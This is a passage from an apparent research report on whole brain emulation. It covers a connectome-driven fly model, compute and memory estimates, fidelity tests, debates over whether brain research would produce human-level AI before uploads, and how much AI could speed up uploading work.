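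Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, replied that uploading comes in levels. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that Shiu's original model would then already have been a partial upload, and so would any brain model based on real wiring.

More of these demonstrations followed when the map of the male fly's nervous system came out. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined videos of virtual fly brains playing computer games. The maker of the best-known one said that the fly had learned one track of the music game Beat Saber and couldn't play any others. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find didn't form a complete loop from the senses to movement.

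### An untrained fly

In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, published a much better test in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons. They kept the numbers from Shiu's model, trained nothing, and connected the network to a virtual body with two fixed rules, one for the senses and one for the legs.

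They then placed the fly in nine walled arenas with 32 odour sources in total, and it reached 95 per cent of the sources. The team also shuffled the wiring so that each neuron kept the same number of connections but had different partners, and this fly reached 18 per cent. When they switched off the original fly's senses and played back its leg commands, the original fly reached 2 per cent. The shuffled-wiring result answers Turaga's objection for this model, since a random network in the same body did far worse.

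The team also tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and wrote down beforehand what would count as success. Seven passed. For example, sugar activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and bitter tastes suppressed it. Four others worked only in part or with help, and four failed. In most cases the team could say what was missing:

- The neuron that triggers an escape jump had almost no effect on the jumping muscle's neuron. In a real fly, gap junctions connect them, and the map doesn't include those. When the team added a connection by hand, the pathway worked.
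- Some steering neurons had the right effect only when the whole network received random background input, because a living brain is never silent.
- A neuron that normally quiets the fly's memory centre excited it instead, because the software had misidentified its transmitter.

In the model's memory centre, an odour activated 68 per cent of the main cells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly, so different odours produced nearly the same response. The team fixed this by reducing the output of one class of neuron to 15 per cent of its original strength. They then added a rule from earlier fly research, in which dopamine weakens certain synapses, and the simulated fly learned to avoid an odour it had previously approached.

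This is the strongest evidence so far that wiring contains much of what is needed for a working model, but the model is still far from an emulation. A fixed rule turns the activity of the leg neurons into forward steps, so the network doesn't have to coordinate a natural walk. One pair of steering neurons turned the virtual fly in the opposite direction from a real fly. The learning rule covers only one kind of synapse, and the team knew that rule only because biologists had studied that part of the fly for decades.

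The repairs also depended on knowing what a neuron should do. Minnick and colleagues could find the missing gap junctions because they knew that the escape neuron is supposed to cause a jump. For most circuits in the human brain, nobody knows what each neuron should do.

### Computers

A human brain model needs a very large computer, but companies already own enough chips to run one. The usual estimate assumes neurons with five compartments and a model that updates everything 10,000 times a second. Each neuron then takes about 3.5 million operations a second and each synapse about 80,000. There are far more synapses than neurons, so they account for 98 per cent of the total:

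(8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 3.5 × 10⁶) + (1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 8 × 10⁴) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

The H100, an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of AI computing, can do about 67 trillion operations of this kind each second, so the model would need roughly 200,000 chips. In practice it would need 400,000 to a million, because the chips would spend most of their time fetching the state of every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second.

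Nearly all of that computation is unnecessary. A typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second, so no spike arrives at the synapse in more than 99.9 per cent of the updates. An event-driven simulation updates each synapse only when a spike arrives. Between spikes the synapse's state decays along a known curve, so the computer can calculate its current value in one step. For a neuron that fires once a second, this reduces the work per synapse from 80,000 operations a second to about 100.

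The whole simulation speeds up by less than that, perhaps 10 to 50 times, because the neurons still need constant updating and chips are slow at sending spikes to thousands of scattered synapses. That speedup is still enough to make memory the main limit. The computer has to store the state of every synapse, active or not, which comes to around 3.5 petabytes if the simulation includes learning. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so this would take over 40,000 chips. If the weakest synapses turn out not to matter, 10,000 might be enough.

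At $2 per chip per hour, running one person would cost between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour, which is far too expensive for most purposes but affordable for a demonstration. By one forecast, the world would have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, so a single emulation would use at most about 0.1% of them.

In the largest attempt so far, researchers in 2024 simulated 86 billion very simple neurons on 14,000 chips, and each second of brain time took two minutes. Engineers would also have to get tens of thousands of chips to exchange spikes within a fraction of a millisecond, which nobody has done at that scale. All these figures assume that five compartments per neuron are enough. If an emulation had to follow individual molecules, no foreseeable computer could run it.

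### How to tell whether a model is faithful

There is no agreed test for a brain emulation, partly because people want emulations for different purposes. A model for testing drugs needs to respond correctly to drugs, whereas an upload also has to keep one person's memories and character. In March 2026 Eon Systems said it was drafting a way to specify how faithful an emulation or upload is.

Since even a perfect copy would soon diverge from the original, a good test has to ask whether the model responds as the brain would, allowing for the brain's own variation. Most proposals therefore involve changing something and checking the result. Kording and colleagues suggest doing this at three scales, with the tests fixed in advance:

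1. For a synapse, predict how strongly and how quickly the receiving neuron responds, including when a drug is present.
2. For a whole cell, predict how its firing changes with its input, and what happens when a drug blocks some of its channels.
3. For a circuit, predict how the activity of many neurons changes when researchers switch some of them on or off.

The drug or intervention used in the test must be absent from the model's training data. Otherwise the model could pass by reproducing that data, as the diary-trained chatbot does.

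They would begin with the retina, because scientists can control exactly what light goes in and record the spikes that come out. If their method fails even there, they say, the programme fails. Next, they would use the worm to test whether adding molecular data to its known connectome improves the predictions.

The Carboncopies Foundation wants to examine a model's internal activity both at rest and during a task. For example, flies have a group of neurons that work like a compass, so a faithful model of a fly's brain should show the same compass activity. The foundation is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge to encourage such tests.

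Zanichelli and colleagues scored published models of five species from 0 to 3 on ten measures, and no model scored highly on all ten. They count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons, and BAAIWorm includes fewer.

Nobody has agreed on how much error is acceptable, either. In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader was optimistic because artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or add noise, and suggested that individual neurons matter less in a large brain than in a worm's. Another replied that such errors are mostly independent and tend to cancel out, whereas leaving out a signalling chemical would shift the whole brain in the same direction, which is why a tiny dose of LSD has an enormous effect. The first reader answered that LSD also visibly changes a few neurons in a dish, so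 a cheap test would catch that kind of error.

That seems right for fast errors, but an error in the slow rules might not show up until the model had been running for weeks, and a researcher would have to compare the model with a living animal over the same period. Checking a model of a person would be harder, because there would be no living original to compare it with. The team would have to rely on recordings from before death, people who knew the person, and earlier tests of the same method on many animals.

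### Data, ideas or machines?

Computing power is the smallest obstacle, unless an emulation needs molecular detail. The main disagreement is over whether the field lacks data or ideas.

Kording and colleagues write that the bottleneck is "shared calibration data, not ideas". Results from the fly partly support this. A crude model worked better than many neuroscientists might have expected, and several of its failures came from information that was missing from the map or wrong. Collecting such information for every type of neuron would be slow and dull, but people know how to do it.

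*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* questions whether anyone could build an upload by measuring every kind of neuron and connecting them up, because when the model failed, nobody would know why. Researchers took decades to understand the oxytocin neurons, even though these were easy to reach and the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to explain. The essay's examples show many exceptions to Hanson's argument in *The Age of Em* that evolution should have kept the brain's signals fairly separate from the rest of its chemistry, as artificial ears and eyes suggest.

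But the author doesn't conclude that the work is beyond people. The essay recommends working out what each part of the brain is for, which the author does regularly and finds fairly manageable. It also argues that there can't be too many parts to understand, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes to build the entire body. The brain's design therefore probably involves a few thousand distinct mechanisms at most. That is a lot of research, but thousands of scientists could divide it among themselves.

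The lobster circuit is the best evidence for a limit on human ability, since decades of careful work haven't fully explained its thirty neurons. Neurons may depend on their history and on each other in too many ways for people to work out. If so, understanding them might take billions of experiments, and perhaps only a superintelligence could find a theory that made most of those experiments unnecessary. But biologists have studied the circuit in small laboratories, mostly a few cells at a time, and without the molecular scans that Kording and colleagues want.

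A larger effort on a simple animal would help show which explanation is right. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulating every neuron in the worm in turn and measuring how all the others respond. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments, which is a modest amount of work for a few well-equipped laboratories. They haven't published a budget or a funding plan.

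## Whether brain research would produce human-level AI first

Working out the neuron rules for an upload might also teach people how to build AI. Since at least 2011, some people who study the risks of AI have argued that a human-led uploading project would therefore defeat itself:

1. To upload a brain, people must first learn how brains learn.
2. Anyone who knows that can build brain-like AI, which learns as a brain does but isn't a copy of anyone.
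3. Brain-like AI needs no scan of a person, so somebody would finish it before the first upload.

This argument supports the priority claim if superintelligence follows soon after brain-like AI. It fits badly with the necessity claim, because it assumes that people can work out how the brain learns. Someone who thinks the brain is too complicated for human scientists to understand can't also expect them to build AI by working out how it learns.

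### From the 2011 workshop to Bostrom's book

Many of the people who first discussed this argument hoped that uploads would come before other kinds of AI. An upload would start out with human values, and people would know roughly what to expect from it. The AI safety researcher Anna Salamon polled a workshop at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The vast majority thought that emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI, as Salamon reported in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*

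In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a 2011 talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon said emulation mainly requires computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience (mathematical models of neurons and circuits). She thought computational neuroscience was the likeliest bottleneck, and that more funding could speed it up. But progress in any of these areas would also speed up brain-like AI, and she didn't know whether emulation or AI would benefit more. She also doubted that uploads would stay ahead of AI for long, since uploaded researchers could design AI faster than living ones.

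Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit opposed speeding up emulation. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes from the workshop's report. The participants expected neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a whole brain, to arrive before emulation. Their deciding concern was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave people less time to make it safe.

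One reader of the report didn't see why neuromorphic AI should come before uploading. The reader argued that a good model of a neuron gets you about as close to an intelligent machine as a transistor does. Another replied that evolution had already adapted neurons for intelligence, that the brain shows how to arrange them, and that researchers could simulate its simpler parts before the whole. This reply is reasonable if the useful parts of the brain work fairly well on their own. But if intelligence depends on most of the brain working together, an early model of one part might not be much use.

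Bostrom brought the argument to a wider audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he warned that a push for emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that neuromorphic AI would probably come first, followed by a crude emulation with a "distorted human-ish mind", and only later by a faithful upload.

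Bostrom expected this even though he thought emulation needed no deep theoretical breakthrough and had written with Sandberg in 2008 that it needs far less understanding than explaining intelligence does. The two views are compatible because an AI doesn't have to resemble any real brain, whereas an upload has to reproduce one person's details accurately. An AI programmer who learned a few of the brain's basic principles could fill in the rest with ordinary engineering.

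Some researchers still hope to achieve emulation before human-level AI. In 2024 the Foresight Institute held a workshop in Berkeley, which Sandberg co-hosted, on whether emulation or brain-computer interfaces could advance fast enough to make the arrival of AGI safer.

### Byrnes's examples

The first step of the argument depends on whether people can copy a brain without understanding it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, gives reasons to doubt that they can in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. Two of his examples are the oxytocin neurons and the delayed taste aversion described earlier. Several others also involve cells that don't behave like textbook neurons.

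One example is the synaptic triad, found in the thalamus, which passes signals from the senses to the cortex. An incoming axon excites both a relay cell, which sends the signal onward, and a neighbouring cell. A dendrite of the neighbouring cell then releases a chemical that inhibits the relay cell. This dendrite acts as an output, so software that treated every dendrite as an input would get the connection backwards.

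A good electron microscope image could reveal this oddity, because it would show packets of signalling chemicals inside the dendrite. Byrnes is more worried about how many other oddities there are. People who favour copying often assume that the brain builds an enormous variety of circuits from a small number of standard parts, which would make it easier to measure the parts than to understand the circuits. If there are about as many strange parts as kinds of circuit, copying loses that advantage.

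Gene activity in neurons is another example. Nearly every cell in the body has the same DNA, but each uses only some of its genes. Chemical changes in the nucleus can keep a gene on or off for a long time, and so permanently change how a neuron responds, even if its connections look the same. A few scientists, including Randy Gallistel and David Glanzman, think this kind of storage inside the cell is central to memory. Byrnes thinks they go much too far and that people learn mainly through changes at synapses, but he also doubts that an emulation could ignore the nucleus altogether.

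This is a problem for davidad's argument that a scan can leave out a cell's DNA, because a slow change in how a neuron uses its genes could alter every quick response it makes afterwards. A scan might still detect the change indirectly if it affected the proteins in the neuron's membrane.

The longest-running dispute among the examples is over how eyes detect motion. A circuit can do this by comparing the light at two neighbouring points, with one signal slightly delayed. In a model based on a weevil, the two signals arrive together and strengthen each other when something moves in the direction the circuit detects. In a model based on a rabbit, one signal blocks the other when something moves in the opposite direction. Biologists have argued over these models for more than half a century. A 2017 wiring map of the fly's motion circuit showed which synapses were excitatory and which were inhibitory,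 but even this didn't settle the dispute, according to a history of neuroscience that Byrnes quotes.

Yet Lappalainen and colleagues did not need to choose between the two theories before building their successful model of the fly's motion circuit. This is some evidence that researchers can copy a circuit before they understand how it works, although Lappalainen's team did need to know what the circuit was for.

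Byrnes thinks people will need to know what the circuits do throughout the brain, because otherwise they can't tell when a model has failed. In the parts of the brain that do most of the learning, finding this out would mean finding out how people learn.

### Can copying outrun understanding?

Byrnes associates the opposite view with Hanson and davidad, though he says he may be misreading them. In a passage Byrnes quotes from *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that a brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, so if people can emulate each kind of cell, they can emulate the whole brain at a proportionally higher cost. He expects scientists to understand the cells in enough detail "within a millennium at the most". His argument is a good reason to think emulation will eventually work, but AI developers will need far less than a millennium to reach human-level AI.

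davidad's plan would be much faster, and because a machine-learning model would find the neuron rules, the engineers might never learn anything about the brain that they could use elsewhere. Byrnes imagines the resulting upload as a gigantic list, in which each numbered neuron has a profile of properties and a set of connections.

An upload made by people who understood the brain would look more like ordinary AI software. It would have readable learning algorithms, labelled parts such as a "value function" (an estimate of how good a situation is), and a huge database of what one person had learned. Someone could delete the database and train the software from scratch, give it a cortex with ten times as many neurons, or replace its human drives with a single drive to raise a company's share price. Byrnes therefore expects this kind of upload to lead quickly to brain-like AI. If uploads did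 come first, he thinks they would stay ahead for a couple of years at most.

Byrnes would prefer the gigantic list, because it would let people run many fast copies of someone clever and kind, and anyone who tampered with it would mostly break it. But he doesn't think there is a workable way to make one.

A team could avoid the first step of the argument by building an upload that doesn't learn, since that wouldn't require discovering how the brain learns. Davidad's plan might do this. But an upload that also left out the changes that happen in neurons over minutes would soon stop behaving like the original. One critic of emulation research thinks an uploaded person who lasted only a minute would be about as useful as a current chatbot.

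A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested avoiding neuroscience almost entirely. Researchers would fill a mouse's living space with cameras and sensors, then train a neural network to control a digital mouse until it behaved like the real one. A second network would learn to predict the first one's settings from a scan of the mouse's brain. This might produce a convincing mouse, but if it matched only the real mouse's behaviour, it would be only a simulation. Any memory the mouse never acted on would have to come from the scan, and nobody knows whether the second network could recover it.

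Despite his doubts, Byrnes wants people to map a human brain. Both routes start with the same scan, which he considers the slow and expensive part. If a complete human connectome already existed when scientists learned enough to build brain-like AI, uploads might arrive at nearly the same time as that AI.

Byrnes also expects wiring maps to give AI developers little help. Like a list of a trained network's connection strengths, a map of the cortex mostly records what has been learned and shows much less about the method of learning. Maps should be far more useful for studying the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain hundreds of specialised circuits. He thinks these circuits produce the drives behind human social behaviour, and he would like scientists to understand them before the cortex, so that whoever builds brain-like AI might know how to make it care about people.

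If he is right, only some uploading research leads towards AI. A faster microscope would contribute little, but a theory of how neurons in the cortex change as a person learns could help a great deal.

### Growing a brain instead of scanning one

*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a LessWrong post whose author claims no expertise, suggests producing a human mind without scanning anyone's brain, by simulating how a human nervous system develops from the beginning. An emulation that can learn already has to simulate how adult neurons form and remove connections, so the author reasons that simulating the rest of development might not be much harder.

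Researchers would build the simulation in stages, using chemistry to model proteins, then proteins to model the structures inside cells, then those structures to model whole cells. At each stage they would check the simulation against experiments, then train an AI model to reproduce its behaviour with less computation. Finally they would simulate an embryo and let its brain grow. They would start with roundworms and work up to people gradually, partly to avoid creating simulated beings that suffered.

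This approach is attractive because it may require less measurement. A human cell has about 750 megabytes of DNA, and millions of identical molecules follow the same rules, so researchers could reuse each rule they found. The author also cites AlphaFold's success with proteins as a reason to expect more from AI models of biology.

However, predicting a protein's shape is much easier than predicting how billions of cells will move, divide and connect. A simulated embryo would also have to grow into an adult, which would take about twenty years at the speed of a living brain and require a simulated body and somebody to raise it.

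The adult would be a new person with no one else's memories, so this wouldn't be mind uploading. But it does show that uploading research could produce AI even if scientists avoided theories of intelligence. If they knew exactly how neurons grow and change, they could in principle grow a thinking machine without knowing how it thought.

In practice, the author doesn't expect this to happen before superintelligence. The author concedes that the plan would work only if people paused work on superintelligence for a long time. A short pause might be enough if human-level AGI could do the engineering, but the author calls that a "far shot". One reader objected that a general pause on AI would also stop the successors to AlphaFold that the plan relies on. The author replied that a pause could be limited to general-purpose models above a certain level of ability.

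### The AI that people actually built

Companies built the strongest AI systems of 2026 without copying a brain. These systems are large neural networks, trained first on enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and then by trial and error on tasks such as programming.

Leading AI researchers were sceptical of whole brain emulation as a route to human-level AI more than a decade ago. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked which kinds of research might contribute most to human-level AI. None of the most-cited AI researchers who replied chose whole brain emulation, compared with 46 per cent of people from AGI conferences.

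The original idea of a neural network came from biology, but neuroscience has had much less influence on AI since then. For example, Richard Sutton drew on psychology and mathematics in the 1980s to develop a method for programs to learn by comparing predicted reward with actual reward. Neuroscientists reported nearly a decade later that dopamine neurons seem to do something similar.

None of this shows whether people can copy a brain without understanding it, so the first step of the argument is still open. The fly research gives some support to both sides. Minnick and colleagues' untrained model worked surprisingly well, but they relied on existing knowledge of its circuits to repair it.

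The second step now looks more plausible in one way, because large networks with fairly simple learning rules have acquired many human abilities. This suggests that someone who knew the brain's learning rules could use them to build useful AI without reproducing all of the brain's biology. But brain-like AI would now have to compete with systems that are already very capable. Its best chance might be in learning from less data, since children learn to talk from far fewer words than a chatbot needs.

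The third step is true, and AI developers relied on brain research even less than the argument's supporters expected. They needed no scan of a person and very little new research on the brain.

AI companies are therefore more likely than a human-led uploading project to build human-level AI before uploading works. The original argument matters most if ordinary AI research stalls or governments stop it. Scientists might then have the decades they need to finish uploading, but they could discover how to build human-level AI along the way, even if governments had banned it.

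Researchers don't seem close to producing human-level AI by studying the brain. Our knowledge of how to build neuromorphic systems is "very limited", according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts. The Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, didn't produce human-level AI, and one survey respondent pointed out that it also fell short of its ambitious goals for simulating the brain.

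### How much would emulation research speed up AI?

The April 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day.

The calculation multiplies two rough guesses. Neuroscience accounts for perhaps 3 per cent of progress in AI, and $100 million is about 7 per cent of what the world spends each year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience:

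0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

Lower and higher guesses give a range of 0.2 to 4 days. The highest figure assumes that neuroscience contributes 10 per cent, which allows for a rare breakthrough. For example, a 20 per cent chance each decade of a discovery that saved AI developers five years would save them an average of one year per decade, or 10 per cent.

An average like this can be misleading because, on those assumptions, most decades of brain research would not advance AI at all, while an occasional one would bring AGI years closer. The calculation also assumes that money spent on emulation helps AI about as much as other spending on the relevant neuroscience.

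Opponents of emulation research dispute that assumption. Most neuroscientists aren't trying to reproduce whatever makes people intelligent, but anyone building an emulation has to. Long before they could emulate a whole brain, they would have partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how a single neuron changes over days. AI companies have more money and engineers than neuroscience laboratories, and would probably find uses for these partial emulations sooner.

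On this view, the small influence of neuroscience on AI so far is little reason to expect its influence to stay small, because neuroscientists haven't yet learned much that AI developers would want. The risk that brain research would lead to human-level AI first would grow as emulation got closer to working. Secrecy might prevent this, but a project would have to keep its results from leaking for many years.

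Machine learning could make the problem worse. If a team didn't know how part of the brain worked, it could train an artificial network to fill the gap. A working replacement is easier to train than one that works the way a human brain does, so the result might be more capable but less human. The team would also have shown AI companies how to combine brain data with their own methods. The controller that Jin, Zhu and colleagues trained for a simulated fly is a small example of this.

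Some people want this to happen. Max Schons, who helped write the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, told Asimov Press readers that emulations could help scientists study the computational solutions found in nature and use them elsewhere. Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, plans to collect brain data at several scales. One of its neuroscientists says the aim is to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

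The memo's estimate is probably about right for a modest grant, given how little AI developers have taken from neuroscience recently. It is much less informative about a full attempt to upload a person. Scanning alone might cost $100 billion, a thousand times as much as the grant, and by the same arithmetic, spending that much would bring AGI forward by about two years. Two years is almost certainly an overestimate, because most of the money would go to microscopes and other equipment that have little to do with how brains learn.

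The effect of brain research on AI development probably depends more on how the money is spent than on the total. A team could spend $100 million on scanning and give AI developers almost nothing they could use. The same amount could instead pay for about a million measurements of how neurons change after a stimulus. Uploading also requires these measurements, and AI developers might learn far more from them.

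## How much time stronger AI would save

According to the speed claim, people could develop uploading on their own, but AI would make the work much faster. How much faster depends on which tasks AI can take over and how long the others must take. Better software can trace a neuron through a stack of images more quickly, but a neuron growing in a dish still takes weeks to mature.

### Which tasks AI could take over first

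In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, davidad ranks the parts of his plan by how soon AI could speed them up, starting with the easiest:

1. Computer vision, which turns raw images into a wiring map. Deep learning started to speed this up substantially in 2017.
2. Modelling how a nervous system behaves, given its wiring. davidad thinks this needs more mathematical structure than deep learning usually has, but that suitable methods aren't far off.
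3. Cleverer microscopy. Software would choose where to point the beam next, so a microscope could collect the same information with fewer electrons or photons.
4. Designing the microscopes and the machines that prepare and slice the tissue.
5. Running the factory that makes the microscopes, which includes planning production, keeping costs down, and dealing with breakdowns and replacements.

Narrow AI could probably do the computer vision, the modelling and the microscope control, because researchers can measure whether each new program does better than the last. Designing new machines is broader work that would need either AGI or human engineers with good AI tools. People can run the factory, so nothing on the list requires superintelligence.

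Finding out why a model's predictions are wrong isn't on this list, but it worries Sandberg. AI assistants could check the software, the scan and the recordings faster and in parallel. But if those checks found nothing, someone would have to work out what the model was missing, which takes a deep understanding of the field and good judgement about what to test next. Sandberg thinks this needs intelligence at the human level or beyond, so people or AGI would have to do it.

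Another participant replied that it matters how often researchers get stuck this way. If they face the question a few times a week, an AI that did all their other work might let them face it a few times a day, which would speed up their progress even if the AI never answered the question.

Another idea from the discussion was to design experiments that estimate how many unknown factors affect a piece of tissue, which could show that something is missing before anyone knows what it is. Physicists can similarly learn how a gas's molecules move by measuring how much heat it takes to warm the gas. Such experiments would be difficult, and few neuroscientists try them.

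### What AI already does for research

The best measurements of how much AI speeds up research come from AI companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance probably accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

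The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI research from accelerating further over the next year. This is less encouraging for uploading, because experiments in AI research are usually computer programs and don't require waiting for cells to grow, as some biological experiments do.

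In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities and choose which ideas and results to pursue. The company expects overall progress to be slower than its figures for coding and experiments suggest, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

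Two months later, OpenAI published figures showing that its agents' abilities were uneven. The agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Checking a training run is a bit like watching a room full of microscopes for faults, so agents like these might already be useful to a scanning project. Working out what a model is missing, as Sandberg asks, is more like deciding which ideas to pursue, which OpenAI still leaves to people.

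There is much less evidence from biology laboratories. In November 2026 OpenAI published a benchmark of how AI agents handle everyday laboratory science. But even a perfect score wouldn't show how much sooner a laboratory would get its results, because that also depends on the cells.

### A schedule for uploading after AGI

The April 2026 memo on emulation considers how long uploading would take if AGI arrived tomorrow. It assumes that AI would quickly remove every obstacle that isn't physical. Tracing would need no human labour, for example, and the AI would design experiments far better than people can. Although the memo counts from the arrival of AGI, its schedule therefore describes what a superintelligence could do:

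| Stage | Months | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the neuron rules | 3–12 | Growing two to four batches of neurons |
| Test on mice | 2–4 | Scanning at least one mouse, running the model and correcting mistakes |
| Scan a person | 2–4 | Preparing and imaging the brain |

The stages mostly have to happen in sequence, because a mouse model would reveal little without working neuron rules, and nobody should destroy a human brain before the method works on mice. Together, the stages add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo calls six months very optimistic and more than a year realistic, and concludes that uploading would probably come several years after AGI because a lot could go wrong.

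Finding the neuron rules takes months because neurons grown from stem cells need one to three months to develop working synapses that can change with experience. A team would need at least two batches, one to work out the rules and another to check them. That would take three to six months if computer simulations could replace most of the experiments, and up to a year if they couldn't. Some of the experiments also can't be sped up, such as measuring how a synapse changes over three days.

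Scanning a mouse would take weeks, and a scan that missed an important protein would mean starting again with another mouse. A cautious team might also want to test the method on monkeys, which the schedule doesn't include.

For the human scan, technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each. With expansion microscopy, a block needs about 12 hours for the first gel to set, four hours of chemical treatment, two hours to swell, 12 hours for a second round of gel and swelling, and four hours for each round of staining. Even a microscope with the faster optics described earlier would then take about five days to image the block. A laboratory can process thousands of blocks at once, but even a superintelligent AI could not make an ordinary gel set faster. According to the memo, the chemical preparation would take at least several weeks.

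Scanning a brain in three months would also take about 64,000 of these microscopes. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. According to the memo, assembling them would probably be fairly easy, and the main constraint would be the supply of cameras, lasers and other precision parts.

The schedule therefore works only if companies build the microscopes while other teams are still looking for the neuron rules. Funders would have to spend billions of dollars on the microscopes before anyone knew whether the method worked. More cautious funders would wait for the mouse results, which would delay the schedule by the time needed to build the factories and fill the orders.

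### The limit set by physical steps

Suppose people would need 25 years to develop uploading without stronger AI, and a fifth of that time would be spent on waits that nobody could shorten. Even an AI that did everything else instantly would need five years.

More generally, if *s* is the share of the work that nobody can hurry, and AI does the rest *k* times as fast, then:

time in years = 25 × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

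| Share nobody can hurry | Rest 2 times as fast | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 18.8 years | 13.8 years | 12.6 years |
| A fifth | 15 years | 7 years | 5.2 years |
| A twentieth | 13.1 years | 3.6 years | 1.5 years |

If a fifth of the time goes to waits that stay the same length, doing the rest 10 times as fast instead of twice as fast saves eight years, but going from 10 times to 100 times as fast saves less than two more. A superintelligence would then finish only slightly sooner than a much less capable AI, unless it could also shorten the waits.

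In a LessWrong post, Kwa applies similar reasoning to AI companies. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding and can't do that work any faster, even instant coding can at most double their output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

Nobody has measured the fixed share for uploading. The memo's 7 to 20 months would be only 2 to 7 per cent of a 25-year programme, but the memo's schedule leaves little room for failed attempts.

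In his Asimov Press essay, Max Schons accepts that AI will speed up some parts of the work enormously, but he doubts that these gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. Making one step 10 times faster and another 80 times faster doesn't make the whole project 800 times faster, since each improvement saves time only on its own step. He thinks the main bottlenecks involve handling biological tissue, where chemistry and physics limit how fast the work can go.

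Schons also points out that much laboratory skill comes from years of hands-on practice. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google needed hundreds of attempts over about five years to record 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then scan the same fish's brain. Some would presumably have failed no matter how well the team had planned them.

A long procedure can fail often even when each step is reliable. If each of 30 steps works 95 per cent of the time, the whole procedure works on about 21 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it works on 74 per cent. So AI that helped technicians make fewer mistakes could save a lot of time without speeding up any step. Narrow AI could do some of this by spotting a torn section or a badly stained block early enough to replace it.

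New discoveries could also make the waits longer. Schons mentions that an accurate model of a neuron might need data on hundreds of molecules. If a scan had to record 200 proteins and each round of staining could show five, technicians would have to stain and image every block of tissue 40 times, assuming the tissue survived. A superintelligence might realise sooner that this was necessary, but it would still need the scans or a way to predict what they would show.

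### Amodei's five to ten years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is optimistic about AI and biology but much less so about uploading. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It runs as millions of copies, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can direct experiments by controlling laboratory equipment or instructing people. Such an AI would go well beyond AGI, and by some definitions it would be superintelligent.

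He guesses that such an AI could achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology, including neuroscience, within five to ten years of its arrival. But he thinks uploading would probably take longer. He considers it "almost certainly possible in principle", though he expects significant technological and societal challenges even with powerful AI.

If the obstacles are mainly technical, this implies that uploading would take ordinary scientists more than 50 years, perhaps more than a century, and that Amodei is more pessimistic than the memo's author. Some of the difference could come from social obstacles, since the memo's schedule allows no time for governments to decide whether anyone may scan a person. Amodei doesn't say how much weight he gives each kind of obstacle.

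His reasons for expecting biology to speed up about 10 times and not 100 are similar to Schons's. Experiments take time, many have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and scientists need a certain number of attempts to learn things they can't deduce. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. He thinks the delays set a minimum time for each project, but that a huge number of projects could run at the same time.

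### How AI could shorten the waits

The fixed share in the 25-year example might shrink. Amodei expects physical limits to hold AI back at first, but thinks it would increasingly find ways round them, such as using cells in a dish to learn what used to require live animals.

Amodei gives the gene-editing method CRISPR as an example of a discovery that could have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. They were held back by the lack of an idea, not by slow experiments. Expansion microscopy, which he also mentions as an important advance, let researchers trace neurons without an electron microscope. People came up with both ideas, so shortcuts like these don't require superintelligence, but Amodei guesses that powerful AI would find them at least ten times as often.

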